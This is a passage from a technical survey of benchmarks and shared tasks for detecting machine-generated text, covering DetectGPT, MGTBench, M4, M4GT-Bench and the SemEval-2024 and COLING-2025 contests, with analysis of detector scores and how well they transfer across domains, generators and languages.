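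1. **Perturb.** The program blanks out random two-word stretches of the text until 15% of the words are gone. T5, a language model that can fill gaps, writes something else in their place. In Mitchell and colleagues' main test of the hypothesis, they made 100 such copies of each text.
2. **Score.** A language model computes the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. **Compare.** The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's log probability. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, and a result above the cut-off means "machine".

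In symbols, the difference for a text x with k altered copies x̃₁ … x̃ₖ is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) · Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

As an invented example, suppose the original has a log probability of −250 and five copies have −262, −258, −265, −260 and −255. The copies average −260, so d is 10. Dividing d by the copies' standard deviation, 3.8, gives a normalised result of about 2.6. A human text would more often give a value close to zero.

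The "curvature" in the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper comes from a short derivation. Treat the log probability as a smooth surface f, and take a small random step z from the point x, where z and −z are equally likely. The slope of the surface then cancels out on average, because each step uphill has a matching step downhill. What remains is the bend:

f(x) − E[f(x + z)] ≈ −½ · tr(H)

Here E is the average over random steps, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The left side has the same form as d(x), so a large d means that the surface curves downwards around the text, as it does near a peak. Texts aren't points on a smooth surface, so Mitchell and colleagues imagine a space of meanings in which T5's rewrites are small steps. The derivation therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't prove that it does.

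NPR, which Su and colleagues also proposed, uses the same altered copies but divides their average log rank by the original's. Su and colleagues found that on Wikipedia passages and stories, NPR with about 10 copies matched DetectGPT with about 100.

MGTBench breaks an assumption of both methods. Mitchell and colleagues designed DetectGPT for the case where the model scoring a text is the one suspected of writing it. On texts by five open models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, each scored by the model that wrote it, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia passages and 0.97 on stories. In MGTBench, the scoring model is GPT-2 medium, which wrote none of the texts, and a text that lies at a peak for Claude needn't lie at one for GPT-2. OpenAI didn't let outsiders obtain the probability that ChatGPT assigns to a given text, so He and colleagues had no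 good way around this. Their test is realistic for a teacher who doesn't know which model a student used, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis behind DetectGPT.

DetectGPT can fail even when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text. When Su and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter Llama score its own continuations of Wikipedia passages, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Its results also depend on the model that fills the gaps. The average AUROC was 0.845 with 100 copies from T5-large and 0.867 with 10 copies from the larger T5-3B. Using copies makes DetectGPT slow. In the first version of MGTBench, it took 826 seconds on the TruthfulQA texts, compared with 5.5 seconds for Log-Likelihood.

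### A classifier trained on the suite wins

The other five detectors are trained. Four came ready-made:

- OpenAI's detector, a RoBERTa classifier fitted to GPT-2's output
- the HC3 detector
- GPTZero
- ConDA, whose method carries a detector over from one generator to another without labelled texts from the new one.

He and colleagues made the fifth, which they call LM Detector, by training BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, on the suite's own training texts.

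LM Detector was the most consistent detector in the suite, with F1 scores between 0.950 and 1.000 across all three datasets and six generators. A score of 1.000 means it made no mistakes on a test of about 400 texts. Log-Likelihood, the simplest method, did well on the essays, where one cut-off worked for all six generators. DetectGPT, a much more complex method, had an F1 of 0.227 on ChatGPT's essays.

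On a balanced test, an F1 score limits how the errors can divide between the classes, but it doesn't determine the exact split. If r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f). With an F1 of 0.227, DetectGPT caught between 13% of the machine essays, if it flagged no human essays, and 26%, if it flagged every human essay.

The cut-off probably accounts for part of this. Verma and colleagues also ran DetectGPT on IvyPanda essays and ChatGPT's counterparts to them, and got an F1 of 0.673, which is mediocre but far above 0.227. They scored the texts with GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 medium, and set the cut-off so that the share of texts flagged matched the true share of machine texts. With two classes of equal size, this makes F1 equal to accuracy, so DetectGPT was right about two thirds of the time. On stories, it scored 0.482 even with the adjusted cut-off,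 which is about chance.

Many of ConDA's F1 scores are close to 0.667, which a program would get by flagging every text, and others are exactly 0.000, which it would get by flagging none. A score of 0.000 means that ConDA caught no machine-generated text. A detector can reach 0.667 in other ways (with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.6, for example), but one with some weak ability should get various scores between the two values. The repeated scores at these two points therefore suggest that ConDA put every text in a test on the same side of its cut-off. F1 doesn't show whether ConDA ranked the texts sensibly but had its cut-off in the wrong place.

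So the ranking of the thirteen detectors reflects both how good each method is and how much it had trained on text from the test's own sources. LM Detector was trained on essays from IvyPanda and then tested on more of them. The OpenAI detector was trained on GPT-2's output from years before, and the HC3 detector on answers to questions. The likelihood-based detectors also had the suite's training texts, but could use them only to set a cut-off. The winner in March 2023 had the same kind of advantage as LM Detector, since the suite then consisted of ChatGPT's answers to questions.

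A fairer comparison gives the ready-made classifiers the same training. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors in Academic Writing*, a sequel whose corresponding author, Xinlei He, is the first author of MGTBench. They report that MGTBench's ready-made classifiers roughly caught up with the suite-trained one after further training on the suite's texts. Access to labelled texts of the right kind therefore seems to matter much more than the particular network.

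### New datasets and new generators

He and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. Log-Likelihood with a cut-off set on Reuters scored 0.938 on Essay and 0.335 on WP. By the formula above, 0.335 means that it caught between 20% and 40% of the machine-written stories and labelled the rest human. It probably missed so many because fiction is harder to predict than news, whoever writes it. A machine-written story can therefore look less predictable than a journalist's article, and a single cut-off cannot allow for the difference.

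Verma and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger scoring model. They fitted a perplexity cut-off and a RoBERTa classifier twice, once on the same kind of text as the test set and once on only the other two kinds. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test texts | Perplexity cut-off, same kind | Perplexity cut-off, other two kinds | RoBERTa, same kind | RoBERTa, other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
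| Essays | 0.921 | 0.934 | 0.974 | 0.714 |
| News | 0.822 | 0.719 | 0.994 | 0.883 |
| Stories | 0.841 | 0.490 | 0.976 | 0.957 |

The perplexity cut-off again works on essays but fails on stories. RoBERTa's score barely changes with the switch to stories but falls to 0.714 on essays, only a little above the score for flagging every text.

He and colleagues conclude that trained detectors transfer better between datasets and likelihood-based detectors transfer better between generators. Verma and colleagues' results fit the claim about generators. When they switched from ChatGPT's texts to Claude's, RoBERTa's score fell from 0.981 to 0.878, while the perplexity cut-off's rose from 0.815 to 0.841. Generators seem to resemble one another more in how predictable their text is than in the habits of style that a classifier learns. The claim about datasets looks less secure, because the perplexity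 cut-off beat RoBERTa by more than 0.2 on unfamiliar essays. Trained detectors do better on some new kinds of writing, and likelihood-based detectors do better on others.

All of these texts were tested unaltered. He and colleagues found that altering the machine texts before testing generally lowered scores, often steeply.

### Naming the generator

MGTBench also includes a harder task, text attribution. The detector has to identify the author as a human or one of the six generators, so a random guess is right one time in seven. The trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.927 on this task, and a likelihood-based detector reached 0.374.

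A single score can't distinguish seven classes well. If three generators produce equally predictable text, their Log-Likelihood scores overlap and no set of cut-offs can separate them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation on a six-way version of the task by giving one classifier five likelihood-based scores at once. Its F1 was about 0.35 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 for the best single score. This supports the explanation, but RoBERTa scored 0.82 to 0.89 on the same task, so the five scores together still don't capture most of what distinguishes the generators.

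The trained classifier's 0.927 is also partly due to the new texts. In the June 2023 version, which used short answers to questions, the same approach scored 0.631 on TruthfulQA. It recognised nearly all the human answers but confused the generators with one another, labelling only 42.5% of the newer ChatGPT model's answers correctly. Two of the six generators in that version were ChatGPT models. The third version used longer texts and replaced one of them with Claude, which made the classes easier to tell apart.

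### Frameworks that followed

MGTBench's program may be a more lasting contribution than its ranking of detectors. Several groups have since rebuilt or extended the program, and each has standardised something the original left to the user.

Spiegel and Macko (2023) found it complicated to add new texts or detectors to MGTBench, so they extended its code in *IMGTB*. The program reads most common dataset formats, downloads texts and classifiers by name from the public repository Hugging Face, and records each experiment in a configuration file that another researcher can rerun. It also lets the user choose the small classifier that turns a likelihood-based score into a label, and it draws the charts. IMGTB standardises how people describe and run a test, but leaves the choice of texts open. At its release, it refitted the classifier for every experiment and couldn't save it, so a user couldn't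 study the transfer problem by taking a cut-off from one test and applying it unchanged in another.

MGTBench 2.0, a framework by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, standardises the domain. It has 749,000 texts in the sciences, humanities and social sciences, with the human ones taken from Wikipedia, research preprints and Project Gutenberg books. The five generators include Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. Liu, Zhong and colleagues gave each generator the human text and told it to polish it as an editor, rather than having it write from a prompt or headline. A "machine" text in MGTBench 2.0 is therefore a rewording of something a person wrote, with the person's facts and argument, and a detector that flags it has detected machine editing. A university may not want to call such a text machine-generated.

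Polishing made the task harder for the likelihood-based detectors and hardly affected the trained ones:

| Detector | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the suite | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Binoculars | 0.680 | 0.923 |
| Log-Likelihood | 0.481 | 0.809 |
| HC3 detector, ready-made | 0.280 | 0.743 |

The range covers five generators and three subject areas. Liu, Zhong and colleagues say they used equal numbers of human and machine texts and chose each cut-off to maximise F1. A cut-off that flags every text as machine-generated would then give an F1 of 0.667, yet 24 of the 104 scores they report for likelihood-based detectors are lower. Either the cut-offs weren't the best available or the test sets weren't quite balanced. In both cases, these scores understate what the methods can do.

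The polished texts also had simpler sentences than the originals, whereas in ArguGPT the newest generators wrote more complex sentences than the learners, so what counts as machine style depends on whose writing it is compared with.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tested how well detectors can be updated to recognize a new generator. They trained classifiers to distinguish human texts and those of four generators, then added a fifth generator with almost none of the old training texts still available. After plain retraining, RoBERTa's average F1 over the six classes was 0.599 because it forgot much of what it had learned. The best of the standard remedies raised this to 0.663, while training on all the data at once gave 0.840. Detector maintainers therefore still need to keep the old data and retrain from scratch when a new model is released.

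*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) standardises the whole procedure. Its platform builds datasets, optionally alters the test texts, and trains and scores 26 detectors, compared with MGTBench's 13. It sets each detector's cut-off during training and keeps it for all later tests, so no detector gains from a cut-off tuned to the test texts. It reports recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, as well as F1 and AUROC.

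Li and colleagues' own demonstration shows why a table of F1 scores alone, like MGTBench's main one, is not enough. They tested the detectors on 100 human texts and 100 by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most accurate detector, a classifier trained on 1,600 texts from the same collection, made one error in 200. NPR had 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.667, the same as flagging everything, but its AUROC was 0.800, so it ranked the texts fairly well and only its cut-off was useless. DetectGPT had 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.664, consistent with flagging 99 of the machine texts and 99 of the human ones. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.180 but 72.5% accuracy, because the classifier fitted to its scores reversed their direction.

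The stricter measures, however, need more texts than Li and colleagues used. With 100 human texts, one false alarm is a rate of 1%, so a limit of 0.1% allows none. Log-Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.941, but its recall was 0.30 at the 1% rate and zero at the 0.1% rate. It fell to zero because of one human text that GPT-Neo-125M, the scoring model, rated at least as predictable as every text Qwen had written.

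## M4: training on one source and testing on another

ArguGPT and MGTBench mostly tested detectors on texts much like their training texts. Wang and colleagues designed M4 to test detectors on kinds of writing, generators or languages that their training left out. They assume a black-box setting, in which the tester has only the text and no access to the model that may have written it. Two international contests have since built on the corpus.

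### What is in the corpus

M4 has 147,895 texts. People wrote 35,798 of them, and six generators wrote the rest: ChatGPT, GPT-4, davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022), a Cohere model, and the open models Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz. All the human texts come from collections that other researchers had already published. In most cases, the generator received the title or question that went with a human text and wrote its own version.

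| Language | Kind of text | Generators | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Wikipedia articles | all six | 20,033 |
| English | Reddit answers | all six | 21,000 |
| English | WikiHow guides | all six | 21,000 |
| English | Peer reviews of research papers (PeerRead) | all six | 19,862 |
| English | Abstracts from the preprint server arXiv | all six | 21,000 |
| Arabic | Wikipedia articles | ChatGPT | 6,000 |
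| Bulgarian | News, some of it fake | ChatGPT, davinci-003 | 9,000 |
| Chinese | Answers to questions | ChatGPT, davinci-003 | 9,000 |
| Indonesian | News | ChatGPT | 6,000 |
| Russian | A mixture, from diaries to government documents | ChatGPT, davinci-003 | 9,000 |
| Urdu | News | ChatGPT | 6,000 |

Each of the six other languages has one source and one or two generators. If a detector trained on English fails on Urdu, M4 can't separate the effect of language from that of genre, because the Urdu texts are news and the English ones are not.

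The prompts that Wang and colleagues list are less varied than the two to eight per generator that they describe. Each English domain has three to eight different prompts, but 14 of the 25 listed pairs of generator and domain have only one, as does each non-English source. All the Russian texts by ChatGPT, for instance, come from the same prompt.

English texts in M4 have a minimum length of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, because OpenAI had warned that its own detector struggled with shorter texts. The other languages have a comparable minimum. Wang and colleagues didn't otherwise filter individual texts. They read 10 to 20 samples for each domain and generator, checking only that the model hadn't failed altogether, for example by repeating itself or answering in the wrong language.

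Some odd output got through this light check. BLOOMz's Wikipedia articles average 77 different words, compared with 334 in the human articles and 158 in ChatGPT's. A text of at least 170 words with only 77 different ones must be very repetitive. ArguGPT's filters would probably have removed many such texts.

### One domain in training, another in testing

For each pair of domain and generator, Wang and colleagues set aside 500 human and 500 machine texts for testing and another 500 of each for tuning, which usually left about 2,000 of each for training. They then trained a detector on one domain and tested it on all five, keeping the generator the same.

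M4 runs this test with five detectors. Two are language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained further on the labelled texts. ELECTRA is similar to RoBERTa but was originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped. The third detector, the only one based on likelihood, follows the idea behind GLTR and fits a simple classifier to 14 measurements of how highly a language model ranks each word. The other two are support vector machines. One uses measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, and the other uses NELA, a set of features that other researchers designed for detecting fake news.

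The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent when all the machine texts came from ChatGPT.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv | PeerRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | **99.7** | 48.2 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| WikiHow | 18.3 | **99.7** | 89.3 | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| Reddit | 79.1 | 82.4 | **89.7** | 99.5 | 80.6 |
| arXiv | 91.5 | 75.7 | 95.9 | **100.0** | 52.4 |
| PeerRead | 58.2 | 66.0 | 75.1 | 99.0 | **98.0** |

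When the training and test texts come from the same source, scores run from 98% to 100%, except on Reddit. RoBERTa trained and tested on Reddit detected every ChatGPT answer but also flagged about 21% of the human answers as machine-generated. RoBERTa trained on arXiv abstracts scored higher on Reddit (95.9%) than the version trained on Reddit.

When the training and test sources differ, accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing. The Wikipedia-trained RoBERTa had 48.7% accuracy on Reddit because it labelled almost everything human and caught only 0.2% of ChatGPT's answers. The WikiHow-trained version had 18.3% accuracy on Wikipedia. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 71% of the human articles and 8% of ChatGPT's. The features it had learned to associate with ChatGPT's guides must have been more common in human encyclopedia articles than in ChatGPT's.

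Accuracies in the PeerRead column are not directly comparable across detectors. The published precision and recall imply that only about 24% of the reviews in RoBERTa's and ELECTRA's tests were machine-generated, while the other three detectors had balanced tests. The Wikipedia-trained RoBERTa scored 60.7% without catching any machine-generated reviews, which would be impossible on a balanced test. That score is worse than the roughly 76% it would have got by labelling every review human.

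The table compares the five detectors by their average scores. The first and third columns of figures average the five in-distribution tests, and the others average the 20 tests on a new domain.

| Detector | ChatGPT, same domain | ChatGPT, new domain | davinci-003, same domain | davinci-003, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 97% | 73% | 98% | 57% |
| ELECTRA | 97% | 84% | 94% | 64% |
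| GLTR features | 95% | 86% | 88% | 71% |
| Style features | 97% | 69% | 96% | 66% |
| NELA features | 96% | 73% | 92% | 62% |

RoBERTa does best when trained and tested on the same domain, but it loses most of its advantage on other domains. Wang and colleagues report that ELECTRA is often the best on new domains, and they credit its original training, which resembles the detection task. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Reddit with davinci-003's texts, ELECTRA got 87.9% and RoBERTa got 49.0%. But on average the detector with GLTR features did better than ELECTRA for both generators, and its lead is wider without the unbalanced PeerRead tests. These results suggest the opposite of what He and colleagues concluded from MGTBench, which was that trained detectors transfer better between datasets than likelihood-based ones.

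Detectors usually did best on other domains when trained on Reddit and worst when trained on arXiv or PeerRead. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the peculiar style of academic writing. On texts generated by davinci-003, ELECTRA trained on PeerRead scored between 50.0% and 51.9% on every other domain.

Some detectors, such as the Wikipedia-trained RoBERTa, tend to mistake unfamiliar machine texts for human ones. Wang and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a general tendency, but the arXiv-trained RoBERTa sometimes made the opposite error. When davinci-003 was the generator, it flagged nearly all the machine texts in Wikipedia and Reddit and also about 90% of the human ones. Two detectors that both score around 50% can thus do different kinds of harm, one by missing most machine texts and the other by flagging most human ones.

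### New generators

The next experiment kept the domain fixed and varied the generator. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on texts from one of four generators (ChatGPT, davinci-003, Cohere and BLOOMz) and tested them on texts from each of the four. They did this for arXiv abstracts and for Wikipedia articles. The figures average all 16 pairs, including the four in which the training and test generators were the same.

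| Detector | arXiv | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| GLTR features | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Style features | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| ELECTRA | 76.6% | 72.5% |
| NELA features | 64.3% | 73.7% |

RoBERTa did badly on new domains but was easily the best on new generators. Its averages over only the 12 pairs with a new generator are still 94.7% and 99.2%. ELECTRA did well on many new domains but fell behind on new generators.

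RoBERTa probably succeeded because only the machine-generated texts changed, while the human abstracts in training and testing came from the same source. A detector that had learned to recognise human arXiv abstracts could label everything else as machine-generated, whichever model wrote it. It could have recognised them by their style or by artifacts such as line breaks, although Wang and colleagues checked for reliance on such artifacts and found none. When the domain changes, the human texts change too and this strategy stops working, so a test that changes only the generator is easier than it sounds.

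BLOOMz is an exception to this pattern. On arXiv, RoBERTa versions trained on one of the other three generators scored between 77.7% and 82.6% on BLOOMz's abstracts, because they missed 35% to 45% of them. The RoBERTa trained on BLOOMz scored at least 99% on the other three. The weaker detectors did poorly in both directions. For example, ELECTRA trained on BLOOMz's abstracts caught 2.6% of ChatGPT's.

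Wang and colleagues suggest that BLOOMz writes differently because its developers tuned it mainly on standard language-processing tasks, not on conversation. On Wikipedia, RoBERTa detected at least 99% of BLOOMz's articles whichever generator it had trained on, and davinci-003's were slightly harder to detect. The paper's claim that BLOOMz gives the lowest cross-generator scores for all detectors in both domains is therefore not quite right. ChatGPT and Cohere write similarly enough that a detector trained on Cohere's texts usually did about as well on ChatGPT's.

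### New languages

For the other languages, Wang and colleagues used XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They trained it on one language at a time and averaged five runs. The English training set combined all five English domains. These are the results for ChatGPT's texts.

| Trained on | Same language | Worst other language | Best other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.6% | 57.7% (Urdu) | 97.5% (Chinese) |
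| Chinese | 99.4% | 61.8% (English) | 81.8% (Urdu) |
| Russian | 97.5% | 55.5% (Urdu) | 92.6% (Chinese) |
| Bulgarian | 96.9% | 64.9% (Urdu) | 92.6% (Indonesian) |
| Indonesian | 98.4% | 50.6% (Urdu) | 67.6% (Bulgarian) |
| Arabic | 96.8% | 65.5% (Bulgarian) | 87.0% (Chinese) |
| Urdu | 99.9% | 50.0% (English, Russian) | 51.0% (Chinese) |

The Urdu-trained detector failed most clearly, with an accuracy of 99.9% on Urdu but only 50.0% to 51.0% on the other languages. Its F1 score on those languages was about 0.67, so it was labelling nearly everything "machine". The English-trained detector failed on Urdu in the opposite way. Its accuracy of 57.7% and F1 score of 0.27 imply that it caught only about 16% of the machine texts and flagged almost no human ones.

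The kind of text probably explains some of this. The English-trained detector did well on Chinese (97.5%) and Arabic (96.5%). The Chinese texts are answers to questions, like the Reddit part of the English training set, and the Arabic texts are Wikipedia articles, which the English set also includes. The detector did worse on the Russian mixture and on Bulgarian, Indonesian and Urdu, which are all news, a kind of text missing from the English set. Likewise, the Bulgarian-trained detector did best on Indonesian, which is also news. But a shared domain isn't enough, since the Urdu-trained detector was also trained only on news and got 50.1% on Indonesian.

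Some of these averages come from runs with widely different results. The Indonesian-trained detector averaged 65.9% on English with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the same procedure can produce a useful or a useless detector depending on the random start. Training on all seven languages together gave at least 95% on every language except Bulgarian, where it scored 83.4%, compared with 96.9% for training on Bulgarian alone.

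### ChatGPT six months later

OpenAI updates ChatGPT regularly, so a detector trained on its older answers could become outdated. To test this, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the same Reddit questions with the same prompts in March and September 2023. An XLM-R detector trained on the March answers had an F1 of 99.4% on the September ones. A detector trained on the September answers had an accuracy of 96.0% on the March data and missed 8% of the ChatGPT answers.

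M4 concludes that a detector may remain useful for a newer version of the generator it was trained on. The test covered one product over half a year, with the questions, prompts and human answers unchanged. It gives little evidence of how a detector would perform on a new family of models, which the BLOOMz results address.

### Six people against XLM-R

Wang and colleagues also asked people to tell ChatGPT's texts from human ones. They took 100 Reddit answers and 100 arXiv abstracts, half of each set written by ChatGPT, and showed them one at a time. The six annotators were students or researchers in natural language processing, and only one was a native speaker of English. Each judged about 17 Reddit answers. Wang and colleagues then left out the best and the worst annotators so that the result would reflect average ability, and the other four judged 25 abstracts each.

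The annotators were right on 77% of the Reddit answers and 72% of the abstracts. XLM-R, trained on texts from the same sources, scored 99.6% and 100%. With 100 texts, the difference between 77% and 72% could easily be due to chance. Individual annotators' accuracy on Reddit ranged from 41% to 94%, and the native speaker got only 69%. Wang and colleagues think that familiarity with how language models write mattered as much as fluency in English.

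XLM-R had seen thousands of labelled examples, while the annotators had apparently seen none. A later study gave people a better chance. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 native speakers who had worked with language models and tested them on 16 datasets in nine languages, with newer generators such as GPT-4o. Their average accuracy was 87.6%. In most of the tests, though, annotators saw a human and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one, which is easier than judging a single text. When judging single texts, the one annotator for Arabic tweets was at chance (50.1%), and accuracy on Russian academic summaries was 80.0%. The annotator for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles scored only 50.7% even with the texts side by side.

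The annotators' most common clue was detail. Human texts had more exact numbers, names, dates and links, while the machine texts were general. MGTBench has a similar problem with its machine-written news articles, which were generated from only a headline.

### M4GT-Bench: three tasks from one corpus

Largely the same team then expanded M4 into *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), which has three tasks. The new benchmark adds student essays from the existing OUTFOX collection and news in German, Italian and Arabic. It also adds about 51,000 human texts in English to make the human and machine-generated classes roughly equal in size.

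Wang and colleagues trained detectors to tell human from machine-generated text using all the English generators except one, then tested them on the one left out. RoBERTa scored 99.3% on a random sample of all the data, but between 77.8% and 83.0% on five of the six unseen generators and 60.3% on the sixth, BLOOMz. They interpret this as poor generalisation to new generators.

RoBERTa detected at least 97% of the texts from each unseen generator except BLOOMz, including all of GPT-4's. It lost accuracy because it also flagged between 34% and 42% of the human texts as machine-generated, compared with about 1% in the random sample. A new generator can't by itself make a detector flag more human texts, so something about the human texts or the balance of the training data must have changed.

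Two features of the set-up could explain the lost accuracy. The human test texts were newly added, and Wang and colleagues had cleaned them of stray commas, references, blank lines and the line breaks that PDF conversion leaves in arXiv abstracts. If the human training texts were M4's originals, which apparently were not cleaned this way, RoBERTa may have learned to treat these artefacts as signs of human writing. The training set would also have held roughly four machine texts for each human one, which pushes a classifier towards answering "machine". In either case, most of the loss has little to do with new generators. Only BLOOMz, with a recall of 60%, shows the failure that the experiment was meant to find.

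When Wang and colleagues instead left one language out of training, XLM-R's accuracy on that language ranged from 94.4% for Urdu to 52.7% for Bulgarian. The errors were again mostly false alarms, and XLM-R flagged nearly all the Bulgarian and Indonesian text as machine-generated. Wang and colleagues attribute the worst results to distance between language families. But Bulgarian did worst even though the training data included Russian, another Slavic language, and Urdu did best with no close relative in the data.

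In M4's model-identification task, a detector has to decide whether a text was written by a human or by one of six generators. RoBERTa was right 97.0% of the time when it had trained on all the domains. On a domain it hadn't seen, its accuracy fell to 78.3% for student essays, 51.9% for Wikipedia and 36.6% for arXiv, where guessing would give 14%. MGTBench's near-perfect score on the same kind of task was an in-distribution result and may depend heavily on that.

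Four researchers in language processing each saw five labelled examples and then chose which of four possible authors wrote a text. Their average accuracy was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

In this task, a person wrote the first part of each text, up to half of the words, and a generator wrote the rest. The detector has to find the word at which the author changes, and its score is the average distance, in words, between its answer and the correct one. DeBERTa, trained on peer reviews that ChatGPT or LLaMA-2 (Meta's open model) had continued, missed by an average of 2.6 words on new reviews continued by ChatGPT and 15.6 words on a wider test that included student essays and more generators.

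### SemEval-2024 Task 8: a surprise domain

*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with the same three tasks, part of the yearly SemEval series in language processing. The organisers released training data but kept the test data secret until the end. About 125 teams entered the English human-or-machine track.

The training data consisted of about 120,000 texts from M4's five English domains, with machine texts by ChatGPT, davinci-003, Cohere and Dolly-v2. Teams could check their detectors on a development set from the same domains, with machine texts by BLOOMz. The hidden test set consisted of 34,272 student essays from OUTFOX, a domain absent from the training data. It also added GPT-4 as a generator, but two thirds of the machine essays came from generators in the training data.

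The organisers scored the teams by accuracy. Their baseline, a RoBERTa classifier, got 88.47%, and 15 teams beat it. Genaios won with 96.88%. Another entry got 97.53%, but its file had the wrong name, so the organisers scored it by hand and listed it as unofficial.

Genaios combined the two families of detector. It ran each text through four versions of LLaMA-2, recorded the probability each version gave every token and how uncertain each prediction was, and trained a small network on those sequences of numbers. The runner-up, USTC-BUPT, directly addressed the problem that M4 exposed by training RoBERTa to recognise machine text while penalising it for features that revealed the domain. The team reported a gain of about 8% over plain RoBERTa.

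The leaderboard also shows that detectors can wrongly flag many human essays when tested on an unfamiliar domain. The team ranked 62nd of 124 had a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 68.2%. Given the mix of human and machine-generated essays in the test set, it must have flagged about half of the essays by human students. One team reached an accuracy of 52.52% by labelling every essay machine-generated. Genaios flagged about 4% of the human essays, which is impressive in a contest, but the same rate would lead to about 40 false accusations if a thousand honest pupils each submitted one essay.

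In the multilingual track, the training data covered five languages, and the test consisted of English, Arabic, German and Italian texts. USTC-BUPT won with 95.99%, the baseline scored 80.89%, and Genaios came 35th with 75.67%. In the task of identifying which model wrote a text, the winner had 90.85% accuracy on the student essays. In the task of finding where a text changes from human-written to machine-generated, the winner was off by 15.7 words on average, about the same as the organisers' own DeBERTa in M4GT-Bench.

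### COLING-2025: several surprises at once

The next contest was at COLING, an international computational linguistics conference. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes the English training data, which combined M4GT-Bench, HC3 and MAGE (a collection covering 27 generators) into 610,767 texts. Teams were not allowed to train on anything else.

The organisers tested their RoBERTa baseline on three sets, each less like the training data than the last. Its accuracy was 96.2% on a random sample from the same sources. It fell to 83.1% on a second set, which combined human texts from one benchmark with machine texts from another, some of which had been rewritten to sound more human. On the hidden test set, it was 74.9%.

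The hidden set had 73,941 texts from five collections:

- **IELTS** holds essays by candidates for an English exam that foreign applicants to universities often take, with machine versions by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1.
- **NLPeer and PeerSum** hold peer reviews, with machine versions by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The organisers report them together as "PeerReview".
- **CUDRT** includes news and academic theses.
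- **MixSet** holds emails, game reviews, speeches and other texts, many of them machine-written and then altered, for example by adding typing errors.

Advacheck won the English track with a macro-F1 of 83.07. The organisers also broke down the accuracy of each team by collection:

| Collection | Texts | Advacheck (1st) | Unibuc-NLP (2nd) | RoBERTa baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReview | 22,777 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
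| IELTS | 24,700 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| CUDRT | 22,978 | 67.1% | 75.9% | 72.1% |
| MixSet | 3,486 | 48.0% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| All | 73,941 | 83.1% | 83.3% | 74.9% |

Advacheck, the winner, did worse than the baseline on two of the four parts of the test. It won because it was 26 points better on the IELTS essays, which make up a third of the test. If the organisers had given each part equal weight, Unibuc-NLP would have come first and Advacheck sixth. The ranking therefore depends on how many texts of each kind the organisers happened to include.

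Peer reviews were easy to classify for every team that beat the baseline, probably because the training data contained M4's reviews. The IELTS essays were harder, although the training data also had student essays. The organisers point out that native speakers wrote the training essays, while IELTS candidates are mostly learners of English. The same difference between writers limits what ArguGPT can show.

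The organisers were surprised that some of the weakest teams did best on MixSet. The team in last place scored 82.3% there and 57.2% overall. This happened because MixSet has 2,886 machine texts and 600 human ones, so a program that flags every text as machine-generated scores 82.8%.

The multilingual track tested systems on 15 languages, six of which were not in the training data, and the best macro-F1 was 79.16. The winning team, Grape, did better on two of the new languages, Hebrew (86.7%) and Vietnamese (90.5%), than on Urdu (68.7%) and Italian (52.9%), which were in the training data. Most of the teams and the baseline scored exactly 52.9% on Italian, which suggests that their systems all gave every Italian text the same label.

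For part of that track, the organisers studied which habits gave machine texts away to human annotators, then wrote prompts telling the generators to avoid them. Grape's accuracy was 94.2% on texts from ordinary prompts and 91.1% on texts from the improved ones. The second-placed team's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9%, while a few other teams did slightly better on the texts from improved prompts. One round of improving the prompts lowered some detectors' accuracy, but by far less than a new domain did.

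### Why 96.9 and 83.1 are not comparable

The winning English scores were an accuracy of 96.88 for Genaios in 2024 and a macro-F1 of 83.07 for Advacheck in 2025. The difference in metrics explains almost none of the gap, since Genaios's precision and recall give a macro-F1 of 96.9 and Advacheck's accuracy was 83.11. The drop does not by itself show that detectors got worse as generators improved.

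The test and the training data both changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 test had one new domain, mostly familiar generators, and no texts altered to escape detection. The 2025 test had several kinds of writing, newer generators, learners' essays, and machine texts altered to escape detection. The RoBERTa baseline fell from 88.5% to 74.9%, and the winners beat it by about eight points each year. We can't tell from the two scores whether detection methods improved. That would require running the 2024 systems on the 2025 test or the reverse.

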